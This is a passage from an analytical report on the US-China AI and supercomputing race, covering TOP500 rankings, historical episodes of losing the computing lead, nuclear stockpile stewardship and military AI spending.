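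American chip policy is also ambiguous. The Trump administration has repeatedly loosened controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. Sacks would disagree, since he argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Selling chips to a rival makes some sense when the two countries are competing for customers, though not when they are racing to superintelligence.

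### The TOP500 as a scoreboard

The supercomputer ranking shows how hard it is to say who is ahead, even when every machine runs the same benchmark, Linpack. In November 2026 China had the fastest machine, LineShine, but only 18 of the 500 systems (3.6 per cent), while the United States had 163 (32.6 per cent). LineShine alone, however, provided about 11 per cent of the list's combined Linpack speed. Officials in both countries can truthfully claim to lead, depending on whether they cite the fastest machine or the number of systems.

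Submission is voluntary because the list's compilers have no authority to make anyone run the benchmark or open a machine to inspection. The benchmark can occupy a whole supercomputer for hours, so owners who do not want publicity have little reason to run it. Chinese centres may also have a reason to stay quiet, since a high score could attract more restrictions like those the United States put on processor sales in 2015. That motive is plausible, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

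Adding Tianhe-3 and New Sunway, the two unlisted Chinese machines known from the study of reactor steel, would raise China's total only from 18 systems to 20, but it would make a bigger difference among the fastest machines. Of the five exascale machines on the list, the United States has three, China one and Germany one. If both missing machines reached one exaflop/s on Linpack, China would also have three. This is a guess, because it relies on the machines' theoretical peaks, and a machine with a weak network or frequent breakdowns could fall well short of its peak. China may have other machines that nobody has described, and some American owners don't submit theirs to the list either.

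Most of the largest AI clusters are also missing from the list, so LineShine's first place and America's 163 systems are almost no help in judging which country could train the most capable AI.

### How a mistaken belief can start a race

Belief in a race is widespread in Washington. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives examples from both parties. Joe Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Rendall and colleagues quote a similar claim from Donald Trump, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

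Companies have encouraged this. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the administration's AI plan and invoked it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules on training data. Transformer also repeats a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

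A false claim of this kind can become true through a security dilemma. In the version of the trust dilemma where each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose each government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will hold back, so both do. A lobbying campaign then persuades Washington that the chance is only 40 per cent, and Washington starts to race. Beijing sees this and no longer has reason to expect restraint, so it races too. Each side now gets 1 instead of 3, and Washington's belief, which was false when it acted on it, has become correct. If mutual restraint were worth 10, as in the original table, Washington's estimate would have to fall below about 11 per cent before it raced. Mistakes are therefore most dangerous when governments see little benefit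 in holding back together.

Scharre gives the example of Germany, which developed chemical weapons before and during the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Both armies ended up with a weapon that made their soldiers suffer more and gave neither a significant advantage.

Triolo describes two ways something similar could happen with AI. If officials on either side believed the other was pulling ahead, they might direct scarce chips to one or two favoured companies, creating the state-backed projects that the other side had feared. Or Chinese leaders might conclude that American companies were close to AGI and take action they would not otherwise have considered against Taiwan, where those companies' chips are made. He thinks the prophecy is already fulfilling itself. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that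 contributors to a Cambridge University anthology share the worry.

There is some evidence that American fears of losing an AI race pushed China to develop its own chips faster, but much less that they have turned its government toward superintelligence. China was planning to use its own technology in its supercomputers by 2011, and Transformer traces the American fears to 2017, after the Chinese government published its plan to lead the world in AI. American talk of an AI race therefore cannot have caused either decision. It did contribute to the chip controls of 2022, and Triolo says that even Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, now more or less admits that the controls have sped up China's progress.

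Talk of a race may also have weakened the case for AI safety within China. The American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, came out in July 2025 while Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant at one meeting there said this opening made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but a race could plausibly begin this way, with the people who would have argued for restraint losing influence first.

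If Beijing did start to pool computing power for AGI, Americans who believe in the race would say China had planned it all along, and sceptics would say the United States had provoked it. The timing would help to decide between them. It would favour the sceptics if the programme began soon after a new American restriction, but would suggest that the race was real if the programme turned out to have begun years earlier.

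## What happened when a state lost the lead in speed

Advocates of staying ahead say that falling behind is dangerous and that a lost lead is hard to regain. In the 1980s Americans feared that Japan would overtake them in AI, and since 2002 the United States has lost first place on the TOP500 five times. In most of these cases, enough time has passed to compare what officials feared with what happened.

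### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would reason as well as calculate. Its engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine derives the consequences. Given a list of parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the machine can find everyone's grandparents without step-by-step instructions. The engineers wanted many processors to draw such inferences at the same time. They also hoped for an operating system that could infer what a user wanted and do it, according to Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and the workforce at about 100 young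 engineers.

Japan's stated aims concerned industry and prestige more than weapons. The American AI researcher John McCarthy described the project in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) as an attempt to break Japan's habit of copying foreign technology. A Japanese planning document quoted by Creative Computing (1984) said the project would also give the country "bargaining power".

Many Americans feared that Japan would overtake their computer industry. According to a June 1992 *New York Times* report reproduced by Watkins, American companies responded by forming a research consortium in Texas, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and the Defense Department began a large programme to develop intelligent machines, partly to meet the Japanese challenge.

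By 1992 the Japanese project was ending in disappointment. It had missed many of its goals, the computer industry had moved in another direction, and the government was offering the software free to anyone. Outside evaluators were kinder. Ehud Shapiro (1992) thought that the engineers had reached their technical goals and that giving away the software fitted the original plan. But their applications had not shown that logic programming was better than other methods. He thought this was partly because the engineers had developed them in an artificial setting, away from people who needed them. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* credits the project with raising Japan's prestige and bringing its researchers closer to colleagues abroad, but criticises its managers for fixing ten years of basic research in advance.

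*R&D History of the FGCS Project* claims that the project's engineers built the fastest machine for processing symbols, such as logical statements. If so, Japan won the speed contest it had chosen but gained little commercially from it.

### What Strategic Computing achieved

The Defense Department responded with DARPA's Strategic Computing programme. In their history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), the historian Alex Roland and Philip Shiman report that DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993, about 2.4 times the Japanese budget. DARPA commissioned the book but stopped funding it before they had finished, and never gave them complete access to its records.

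Japan was only one reason for this spending. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, believed that American computer research had been underfunded since the mid-1970s. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, linked Kahn's plan to President Reagan's military build-up and to worries in Congress about Japanese competition. Cooper was willing to promise specific applications, which Kahn considered a fool's errand, according to the Good Science Project. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* notes that each application was meant to appeal to a different armed service: the pilot's assistant to the Air Force, battle management to the Navy and robotic vehicles to the Army.

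The results were mixed. DARPA never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, and it cancelled both the autonomous vehicle and the pilot's assistant. The biggest disappointments were computer vision and a general-purpose expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. But the Navy received two useful planning systems, and the research on speech and language met or exceeded its goals. DARPA also helped show that computers could run faster by dividing work among a very large number of processors. Some people said that one logistics program contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything DARPA had spent on AI under the programme. Roland and Shiman repeat this claim but don't calculate the savings.

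The American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during those ten years, despite fears that Japan would overtake the United States. Roland and Shiman credit many programmes and companies, including Microsoft and the film and games businesses that developed computer graphics. They also note that even some supporters of Strategic Computing thought Japan had taken the wrong path before the United States reacted. The episode is therefore better evidence that the fear was exaggerated than that spending $1 billion averted a disaster. Strategic Computing's critics were also mistaken, at least in the short run, because the programme did not produce the autonomous weapons they had feared.

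### The Earth Simulator

Japan took the lead in speed in June 2002. The Earth Simulator, in Yokohama, reached 35.86 teraflop/s on Linpack, almost five times the speed of the previous leader, the American ASCI White. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004* calls this jump unparalleled in the list's history. The machine cost ¥60 billion, and scientists used it to model the global climate and processes inside the earth. According to MIT Technology Review, Japan built it to advance climate science, not to win bragging rights, so at most one side was racing.

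The designers used vector processors, which apply the same operation to a whole list of numbers, and gave them fast access to memory. American laboratories mostly bought commercial parts, which were cheaper because manufacturers could spread development costs over a larger market. The House Committee on Science's *Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act of 2004* (2004) acknowledges that this choice made some kinds of research difficult.

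Some American officials were alarmed. The DOE Office of Science's *Reasserting U.S. Leadership in Scientific Computation* declared that "the U.S. has lost the lead in climate science research". It estimated that climate programs ran 10 to 100 times faster on the Japanese machine, and said that American climate scientists had to go to Japan and form partnerships there. The office was asking for money, however, and Japan's success had exposed a shortage that already existed. The office admitted that even earlier it had been able to meet only a third of its needs for high-performance computing. In the Associated Press's *Japan Supercomputer World's Fastest* (2002), Jack Dongarra, who helps compile the TOP500, likewise said that American climate researchers had used inferior machines for years.

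Witnesses and lawmakers disagreed about how serious the problem was. Vincent Scarafino, a manager at Ford, warned the House Committee on Science (2003) that better computers were essential to the future of the American car industry. Nextgov's *U.S. lags in supercomputing, experts say* (2003) quotes the committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, as saying that the country was "not at a point of crisis" but had reason to worry. The following year Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory called the United States "the undisputed leader" in supercomputer development. He was more impressed by Japan's long-term investment than by its technology. The Computing Research Association's *Highlights from the House Science Committee HPC Hearing* (2004) put the Japanese machine's price at $400 million, four times that of a leading American one.

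The financial response was modest. A Senate bill would have authorised $800 million over five years, including $500 million for a machine 100 times as capable as the fastest then in existence, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Hearing on High End Computing at DOE* (2004). The House committee approved $165 million over three years. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately. Congress provided $30 million for the first year of the Energy Department's effort, according to the Computing Research Association's *Supercomputing Authorization Heads to President* (2004).

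The department had already chosen Oak Ridge National Laboratory to build a machine faster than the Earth Simulator. Nextgov's *Oak Ridge gets super win* (2004) gives the expected cost as $150 million to $200 million over five years. Federal spending on high-end civilian computing research had been rising since before the scare, so officials could not fairly attribute all of its growth to Japan. Government Executive's *Scientists seek revamped federal supercomputing effort* (2002) gives an increase from $462.2 million in 1998 to an expected $846.5 million in 2003.

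The United States had already regained first place when President George W. Bush signed the new law on 30 November 2004. That month, Government Executive's *Agencies in race to smash supercomputing records* (2004) reported that IBM's BlueGene/L and another American computer had overtaken the Earth Simulator.

### The National Research Council's verdict

*Getting Up to Speed*, a 2005 report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that Japan's first place was not a compelling sign that the United States had lost its technological lead. According to the report, American security was "not necessarily endangered" just because a foreign computer could do some calculations faster. It also found that the United States could have built an equally capable machine if it had made a similar investment at the same time.

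The committee defined leadership as a broad ability to acquire the machines that solve important problems soonest and to use them well. By that definition, the United States would have had a problem even without the Earth Simulator. Codebreaking, nuclear stewardship and some scientific work needed custom computers with very fast memory and networks, but these had too few commercial buyers to keep several manufacturers in business. Cray was the only American company still making them. Developing a new product cost Cray nearly $200 million, or about $70 million a year over three years, so supporting two suppliers would cost about $140 million a year.

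Japan had the same weakness and was losing suppliers while it had the world's fastest computer. Two of the three Japanese companies that made such processors had already stopped, and the committee thought the third, NEC, might follow.

### China takes first place

China's Tianhe-1A took first place in November 2010, running about 46 per cent faster than the American machine Jaguar. It held the lead for only one list. The US president's science advisers recommended against responding with a race for speed. China regained the lead in June 2013 with Tianhe-2 and kept it for five years. The table shows every leader since 2002, with its Linpack speed when it first reached the top.

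| Lists in first place | Machine | Country and site | Petaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2002 – June 2004 | Earth Simulator | Japan, Yokohama | 0.036 |
| Nov 2004 – Nov 2007 | BlueGene/L | US, Livermore | 0.071 |
| June 2008 – June 2009 | Roadrunner | US, Los Alamos | 1.03 |
| Nov 2009 – June 2010 | Jaguar | US, Oak Ridge | 1.76 |
| Nov 2010 | Tianhe-1A | China, Tianjin | 2.57 |
| June 2011 – Nov 2011 | K computer | Japan, Kobe | 8.16 |
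| June 2012 | Sequoia | US, Livermore | 16.3 |
| Nov 2012 | Titan | US, Oak Ridge | 17.6 |
| June 2013 – Nov 2015 | Tianhe-2 | China, Guangzhou | 33.9 |
| June 2016 – Nov 2017 | TaihuLight | China, Wuxi | 93.0 |
| June 2018 – Nov 2019 | Summit | US, Oak Ridge | 122 |
| June 2020 – Nov 2021 | Fugaku | Japan, Kobe | 416 |
| June 2022 – June 2024 | Frontier | US, Oak Ridge | 1,102 |
| Nov 2024 – Nov 2025 | El Capitan | US, Livermore | 1,742 |
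| June 2026 – Nov 2026 | LineShine | China, Shenzhen | 2,198 |

The United States led 26 of these 50 lists, China 13 and Japan 11. Before LineShine, the United States had lost first place four times and regained it each time, taking between 19 months and five years. These recoveries are evidence that losing first place does not do lasting damage to a country's ability to build fast computers.

TaihuLight worried American officials more than its predecessors had. Both Tianhe machines used Intel processors, but TaihuLight used Chinese ones. According to the 2016 report by the NSA and DOE, it was faster than all of the Energy Department's computers combined. The participants thought earlier Chinese systems had been impressive only on benchmarks, whereas scientists were using TaihuLight for serious research despite its limited memory.

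Their evidence was the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific work on very large computers. Three of the six finalists were Chinese teams using the TaihuLight supercomputer, and China had never had a finalist before. The winning team simulated the motion of the atmosphere, another modelled ocean waves, and the third studied how the internal structure of alloys changes. These were civilian projects, though published research would reveal little about any secret military use.

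### Whether China led by 2020

The United States regained first place on the TOP500 with Summit in June 2018, roughly when Feldman had predicted that American machines would overtake TaihuLight. Many participants in the 2016 meeting had thought that China could lead by 2020, but Japan's Fugaku took first place that year. China did not lead the list again until 2026.

But the list is a poor test of the forecast because Chinese centres had become secretive. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500* (2026) says that China had submitted no Linpack result between 2019 and LineShine, while TechSpot (2026) says China withdrew its most capable systems in 2023. If the earlier date is right, the 2020 list could not have shown who was ahead.

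China may have taken the lead soon afterwards. In November 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize with a simulation on New Sunway, one of the exascale machines missing from the list. Even at the cautious estimate of 0.96 exaflop/s, New Sunway would have been more than twice as fast as Fugaku. The forecast was therefore wrong about the public ranking, but it may have been only about a year early about the machines.

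The commercial part of the forecast has been less accurate. Participants feared that China's cheaper designs could severely diminish the role of American suppliers. Ten years later, China has built its own supply chain, but American companies supply the accelerators in the four other exascale machines on the list.

### Looking for harm

Nobody seems to have traced a delayed American weapon, a military defeat or a lost market to any of these changes in rank. The 2016 participants could not say how likely such harms were, and Scarafino's warning about cars was a prediction. The National Research Council concluded that the United States had missed opportunities for important advances, but it mainly blamed unstable funding and uncertain policy at home.

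The closest thing to a documented loss was in climate science, where American researchers had much slower machines than their Japanese colleagues. Japan reduced even that disadvantage by sharing its Earth Simulator. Berkeley Lab's *LBNL's Evaluation of Earth Simulator Performance Nominated for Best Paper Award* (2004) describes how a team from the lab became the first international group to evaluate the machine's performance, using scientific applications that mattered to the US Energy Department. But Japan had reason to welcome American climate scientists, and no country would share a machine it used to design warheads so freely.

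Any military harm would be hard to see, because a government would probably classify a fault in a warhead or a delay to a submarine. Engineers might also have chosen a worse design in 2004 because a simulation was too coarse, and nobody would discover the mistake until the weapon was used in war. Economic harm is hard to isolate because a car company's sales depend on wages, exchange rates and fashion as well as on its crash simulations.

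The American response also makes the record harder to interpret. If officials had ignored TaihuLight, the United States might have fallen much further behind, and the harms they feared might have followed. The absence of harm alone therefore can't show whether the alarm was false or the response worked. But in the Earth Simulator's case, the new law can't have prevented much harm before 2005, because it took effect only after the lead had changed hands.

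Rank is also a poor measure of the danger officials described. The 2016 participants worried most about losing access to the latest technology, which the United States never lost. China came closer to losing it in 2015. It had the world's fastest computer but still depended on American chips, and Washington restricted sales of processors to Chinese supercomputing centres, including the one that housed that computer.

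Losing an industry is harder to reverse than losing the lead in speed, because factories close and experienced engineers leave. A laboratory can be first again in a few years by ordering a faster computer, but only if a company still exists to build it. The shipbuilding comparison that participants made in 2016 is a fair warning of this risk. It is a reason for a government to buy steadily from several suppliers, which it could do without ever holding first place.

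The historical record therefore gives little support to the claim that briefly losing the lead in speed is dangerous. The United States has never gone a long time without access to leading chips, so the record can't show what effect that would have. It also can't show what would happen if a rival gained a lead in AI that grew by itself, because none of these supercomputers could design its successor.

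### Weapons or science

The scare over Japanese computing in the 1980s moved money into a military programme, although much of what DARPA bought was general technology. Its plan to give university researchers a way to make and test their own chips, for instance, was useful well beyond weapons. The Earth Simulator, by contrast, led mainly to support for civilian research. The 2004 law supported computers that scientists would compete for time on, and Oak Ridge became the main centre for these machines.

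Nuclear laboratories were spending heavily at the same time. HPCwire (2003) describes Red Storm, a machine intended mainly to simulate nuclear explosions, and a $216 million contract that included ASCI Purple, a 100-teraflop/s machine for the Energy Department's laboratories. That contract alone was worth more than the $165 million the House committee approved for science. The weapons laboratories had concluded years before Japan's Earth Simulator existed that they would need about 100 teraflop/s, so Japan was not the reason they wanted such a machine.

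Of the eight American leaders in the table, four were at Livermore and Los Alamos, which maintain nuclear weapons, and four were at Oak Ridge, which serves mainly civilian science. Fear of falling behind seems to have helped both groups ask for money, and there is little sign that it moved machines from science to weapons. The ranking is incomplete evidence, though, because it omits secret computers, such as those the NSA may use to break codes, and shows only who received the largest machines, not how much each group spent.

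Military spending crowded out other computing research in one case. Reagan protected his missile-defence programme from the automatic budget cuts that Congress imposed in the mid-1980s. According to Roland and Shiman, the cuts fell disproportionately on programmes such as Strategic Computing, so spending on the nuclear arms race reduced funding for research that officials had promoted as an answer to Japan.

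## What the fastest machines and military AI are used for

Only one of the ten fastest computers on the November 2026 TOP500 list, El Capitan, belongs to a nuclear weapons laboratory. It accounts for 18 per cent of the ten machines' combined Linpack speed (1.809 of 9.86 exaflop/s). The speeds below come from the June list, which had the same top ten, and the purposes are those the owners give.

| Rank | Machine | Owner or host | Main stated purpose | Linpack (exaflop/s) |
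|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China | Science, engineering and AI research | 2.198 |
| 2 | El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | Nuclear weapons | 1.809 |
| 3 | Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | Scientific research | 1.353 |
| 4 | Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory, US | Scientific research | 1.012 |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Germany | Scientific and AI research | 1.000 |
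| 6 | HPC7 | Eni, Italy | Oil, gas and other energy work | 0.572 |
| 7 | Eagle | Microsoft, US | Cloud computing, including AI | 0.561 |
| 8 | HPC6 | Eni, Italy | Oil, gas and other energy work | 0.478 |
| 9 | Fugaku | RIKEN, Japan | Scientific research | 0.442 |
| 10 | Alps | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Research and weather forecasting | 0.435 |

The six research machines have 65 per cent of the combined speed, Eni's two have 11 per cent and Microsoft's has 6 per cent. The weapons share is larger among the American government's three exascale machines, all of which belong to the Department of Energy. El Capitan has 43 per cent of their combined speed and comes under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains nuclear warheads. Frontier and Aurora come under the Office of Science.

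### What the count misses

A machine can serve purposes besides its main one. Before El Capitan moved to classified work, scientists used it to develop a tsunami warning system for the Pacific coast of North America. The project won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize. Civilian machines can also run weapons research. A study of airflow over a wing may help design an airliner or a bomber.

Secret machines are a bigger gap, because nobody outside the agencies that own them knows how many there are. The known unlisted machines, Tianhe-3 and New Sunway, would probably score between 0.96 and 1.3 exaflop/s each. If both did only weapons work, the weapons share of the twelve machines would rise from 18 per cent to about a third. If LineShine also did only weapons work, the share would be about half. There is no evidence for either assumption. The research on reactor steel in *Unfolding an Atomistic World*,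 which used Tianhe-3 and New Sunway, is relevant to both power stations and submarines.

The count also leaves out almost all AI clusters. ITPro reports that the largest known AI data centres have the equivalent of 15.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. Jimmy Goodrich, of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, told Reuters that the official number one would not make the top five if the big cloud companies entered their systems (reported in HotNews' *Un model chinez a depășit cel mai rapid supercomputer din lume*). Those companies sell mostly to civilian customers but also to armed forces, and they don't publish how much they sell to each.

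### How stockpile stewardship works

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the last of them on 23 September 1992. The next month President George H. W. Bush signed a law that suspended testing, and later presidents kept the moratorium. In August 1995 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, concluded that the country could have high confidence in its existing warheads without further tests. Bill Clinton then committed the United States to seeking a ban on nuclear explosions of any size.

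The Department of Energy needed another way to find out whether ageing warheads would work. Victor Reis, who ran its defence programmes, designed stockpile stewardship and sponsored a computing programme to go with it, the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1995. The work goes round in a yearly cycle:

1. Engineers take apart a few warheads of each type and look for corrosion, cracks and other changes.
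2. Physicists measure how the materials behave. They fire lasers at small targets, take X-ray pictures of imploding mock-ups, and compress plutonium with explosives without letting it start a self-sustaining chain reaction.
3. Programmers build the measurements into simulation codes and check the codes against records of the old nuclear tests.
4. Designers simulate a warhead with the defects that the engineers found, and vary the quantities they are unsure of, to see whether it would still explode with the intended force.
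5. The directors of the three weapons laboratories report on the condition of the stockpile and say whether they think a nuclear test is necessary.

The simulations have to cover very different events. In a modern thermonuclear warhead, chemical explosives crush a plutonium core until a chain reaction begins. Hydrogen gas in the core fuses and strengthens the reaction. Radiation from this first explosion then compresses a second component, which usually releases most of the energy. An error in simulating an early stage carries through to all the later ones.

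Warheads become harder to simulate as they age because they become less symmetrical. A designer can treat a new warhead as nearly the same all the way round its axis, and simulate only a two-dimensional slice. A crack or a patch of corrosion is in one place, so the designer has to simulate all three dimensions. With 1,000 cells along each side, this increases the number of cells from a million to a billion.

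Finer detail also takes more computation. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells, and the program usually has to take twice as many time steps, so the work grows 16-fold. In general, making the cells k times narrower takes about k⁴ times as much arithmetic. El Capitan is about 18,000 times as fast as the 100-teraflop/s machine that the laboratories originally aimed for. The fourth root of 18,000 is about 11.6, so for a simulation of the same length, the extra speed would make the cells less than 12 times narrower, even if the codes ran as efficiently as Linpack, which they don't. Designers also use the speed in other ways, such as repeating a simulation hundreds of times with slightly different assumptions.

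El Capitan serves the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. According to HotNews, the government uses it to maintain and develop the nuclear arsenal. Critics of stewardship have objected to such development since the 1990s.

### A substitute for testing or a way to design new weapons

Supporters see stewardship as a bargain that worked. The laboratories got computers and lasers, and the country gave up explosive nuclear tests, which had spread fallout in the early years and provoked rivals to test in return. Without another way to check the warheads, a worrying report about one of them would have put the president under pressure to order a test.

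Two of the critics' best-known statements date from 1997. In *End Run*, a report for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, Christopher Paine and Matthew McKinzie argued that the government planned to use simulation to keep designing nuclear weapons under a test ban. That April, Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the Second World War, wrote to Clinton urging him to stop funding work on new kinds of nuclear weapon, including computational experiments. India had made a similar argument in 1996, when it refused to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty partly because the treaty let the advanced nuclear powers keep improving their weapons in the laboratory.

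Later events partly support the critics. In 1997 the United States fielded the B61-11, a ground-penetrating bomb, without a nuclear test. But engineers had put the nuclear parts of an existing bomb into a stronger case, so the result was more a new military capability than a new nuclear design, and it depended little on supercomputers that were still being planned.

The Reliable Replacement Warhead is a better test of the dispute. Congress started the programme in 2004 to produce simpler, longer-lasting warheads, and the NNSA intended to certify them without nuclear tests. The laboratories were willing to design a new warhead with the help of simulation, but Congress refused to fund the programme in 2008, and the Obama administration ended it the next year.

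Politicians have since allowed a similar project to go ahead. The W93, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, is under development, and the NNSA says that its main nuclear components will be based on designs that are already deployed or were tested before 1992. This restriction suggests that simulation gives designers enough confidence to depart somewhat from a tested weapon, but not enough to deploy one that isn't based on a tested design. The critics were therefore right that computers would help warhead design continue. There is no public evidence for the stronger fear, that a state could use them to field an entirely new type of weapon without ever exploding one.

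Simulation also favours the countries that have carried out the most nuclear tests, because programmers need test data to check their codes. China has carried out 45, fewer than a twentieth of the American total, and a faster supercomputer would not make up for the missing data. Because the United States already has the most data, it might gain less than China from a general return to testing.

The moratorium has looked less secure since October 2025, when Donald Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests were of other parts of the weapons and involved no nuclear explosions. As of autumn 2026, the United States had not conducted an explosive nuclear test since September 1992.

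### Chinese military computing

The best-documented military use of Chinese supercomputers is research on hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre. At such speeds the air around the vehicle becomes hot enough to change chemically. Wind tunnels can reproduce these conditions only partly and usually only briefly, so designers depend heavily on simulation.

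A supercomputer at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center calculated the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles, according to a news report quoted by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021). A major general in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) ran the centre. Phytium, which presents itself as a commercial chipmaker, had connections to the PLA's research institutes. The reporters relied on public documents and former officials and analysts, many of them anonymous, so the general's position is better established than the details of the calculations.

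The US government acted on similar concerns that week. It put Phytium, two other chip organisations and four national supercomputing centres on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) gives "support to China's military modernization" as a reason. The rule, in the Federal Register (2021), required officials to refuse licences by default.

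One of the four centres, in Shenzhen, now houses LineShine. The listing is evidence that American officials thought the centre had military users, and it gave the centre a practical reason to build its next machine from Chinese chips. The listing is not evidence about LineShine itself, because the developers began work on its hardware two years later.

Hypersonic weapons research, though a high priority, has not always had access to the best machines. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese supercomputer 'too slow' to compete in race for hypersonic weapons* describes a paper in which a scientist named Ye complained about a lack of computing power. Some Chinese computer scientists told the newspaper that computers such as Tianhe-2 were "face projects", built to win a place on the TOP500 rather than to meet a particular need. They added that software was underfunded, so users could not get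 the full speed out of the hardware.

If the complaint was accurate, China's weapons designers did not get its best computers during the race for first place, contrary to what critics of military computing would expect, and a top ranking did not lead to better weapons, contrary to what advocates of staying ahead would expect. The complaint fits the criticism about waste better. But a researcher who wants a faster computer has a reason to describe the present one as inadequate, and the account predates China's exascale machines.

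### What LineShine does

Far more is known about LineShine's civilian work. Dongarra counts 14 entries for the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes that used the machine. Three of them became finalists for the main prize and three for the climate prize. The examples below are from his report.

- A search for drugs covered 10 trillion compounds in 22.6 hours. That is about 120 million compounds a second, or ten for each processor core, which is much too fast for a detailed physical simulation of each one. An AI model does most of the sorting, and slower simulations correct it from time to time.
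- A simulation of the brain included 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the number in a human brain.
- Researchers simulated a real earthquake on a grid of a trillion points, to help officials decide where to send help.
- A materials study followed 1.34 trillion atoms in a magnetic alloy that might be useful in low-power electronics.
- Engineers modelled the airflow around a complete aircraft, using 10 billion cells.

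Other published work fits this pattern. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes the brain simulator, and *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026) uses LineShine to calculate how electrons behave in materials. In *LineShine*, Lu, Feng and Fu (2026) say that many applications have used the whole machine, in fields including fluid dynamics, neuroscience, biomedicine and Earth observation. Sun Yat-sen University also lists running large AI models among the machine's uses.

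Several of these subjects have military uses. The aircraft simulation would be useful to an air force, and LineShine's detailed studies of turbulence close to a surface would be useful to a missile designer, since turbulence affects heating and drag. A method that Dongarra mentions for compressing satellite images would suit spy satellites as well as crop surveys. None of this shows that the Chinese military uses LineShine. The civilian work is real and took up large parts of the machine. The brain simulation, for example, ran on 18,432 of the 22,680 nodes. But the centre chooses what to publicise, and nobody has released a log of how the hours were divided, so the papers can't rule out secret work at other times.

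### What armed forces buy when they buy AI

Budgets are a more direct guide to military AI than a list of computers, though their labels can be misleading. In its fiscal 2026 budget request, the Pentagon gave autonomy its own section for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion. About $9.4 billion of that was for uncrewed aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater vehicles and $210 million for ground vehicles. Another $1.2 billion was for software to make the systems work together, and about $200 million was for AI and automation technology itself.

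About 90 per cent of the money was for vehicles, and AI is only part of a vehicle's cost, which also includes the airframe and engine. The total therefore overstates spending on AI, but it is a fair indication of what the money is for, because the armed forces want most of these vehicles for surveillance, strikes or accompanying crewed aircraft in combat. The Pentagon also pays for AI under other headings, including intelligence, logistics and secret programmes.

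China publishes no comparable budget, so researchers work from purchase notices. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined nearly 350 AI-related contracts that the PLA and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. They estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about as much as the American military. Autonomous vehicles were a large category, and the buyers also wanted software for surveillance, electronic warfare and predicting when equipment would need repair. A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), found more than 2,800 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. Many of the suppliers were fairly young private companies.

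Both studies show that the two armies buy a similar mixture. Much of it is for finding and attacking an enemy, but an airline could also use some of it, such as the software that predicts repairs. Neither study can show how much China spends now, because the notices leave out secret purchases, which probably include the most sensitive weapons. The studies also drew on different sets of notices, so the larger number in the second doesn't measure growth.

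### Project Maven

In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Contractors first trained software to recognise 38 kinds of object in footage from the campaign against Islamic State, and analysts decided what the objects meant. After Google withdrew from the project, other companies continued the work.

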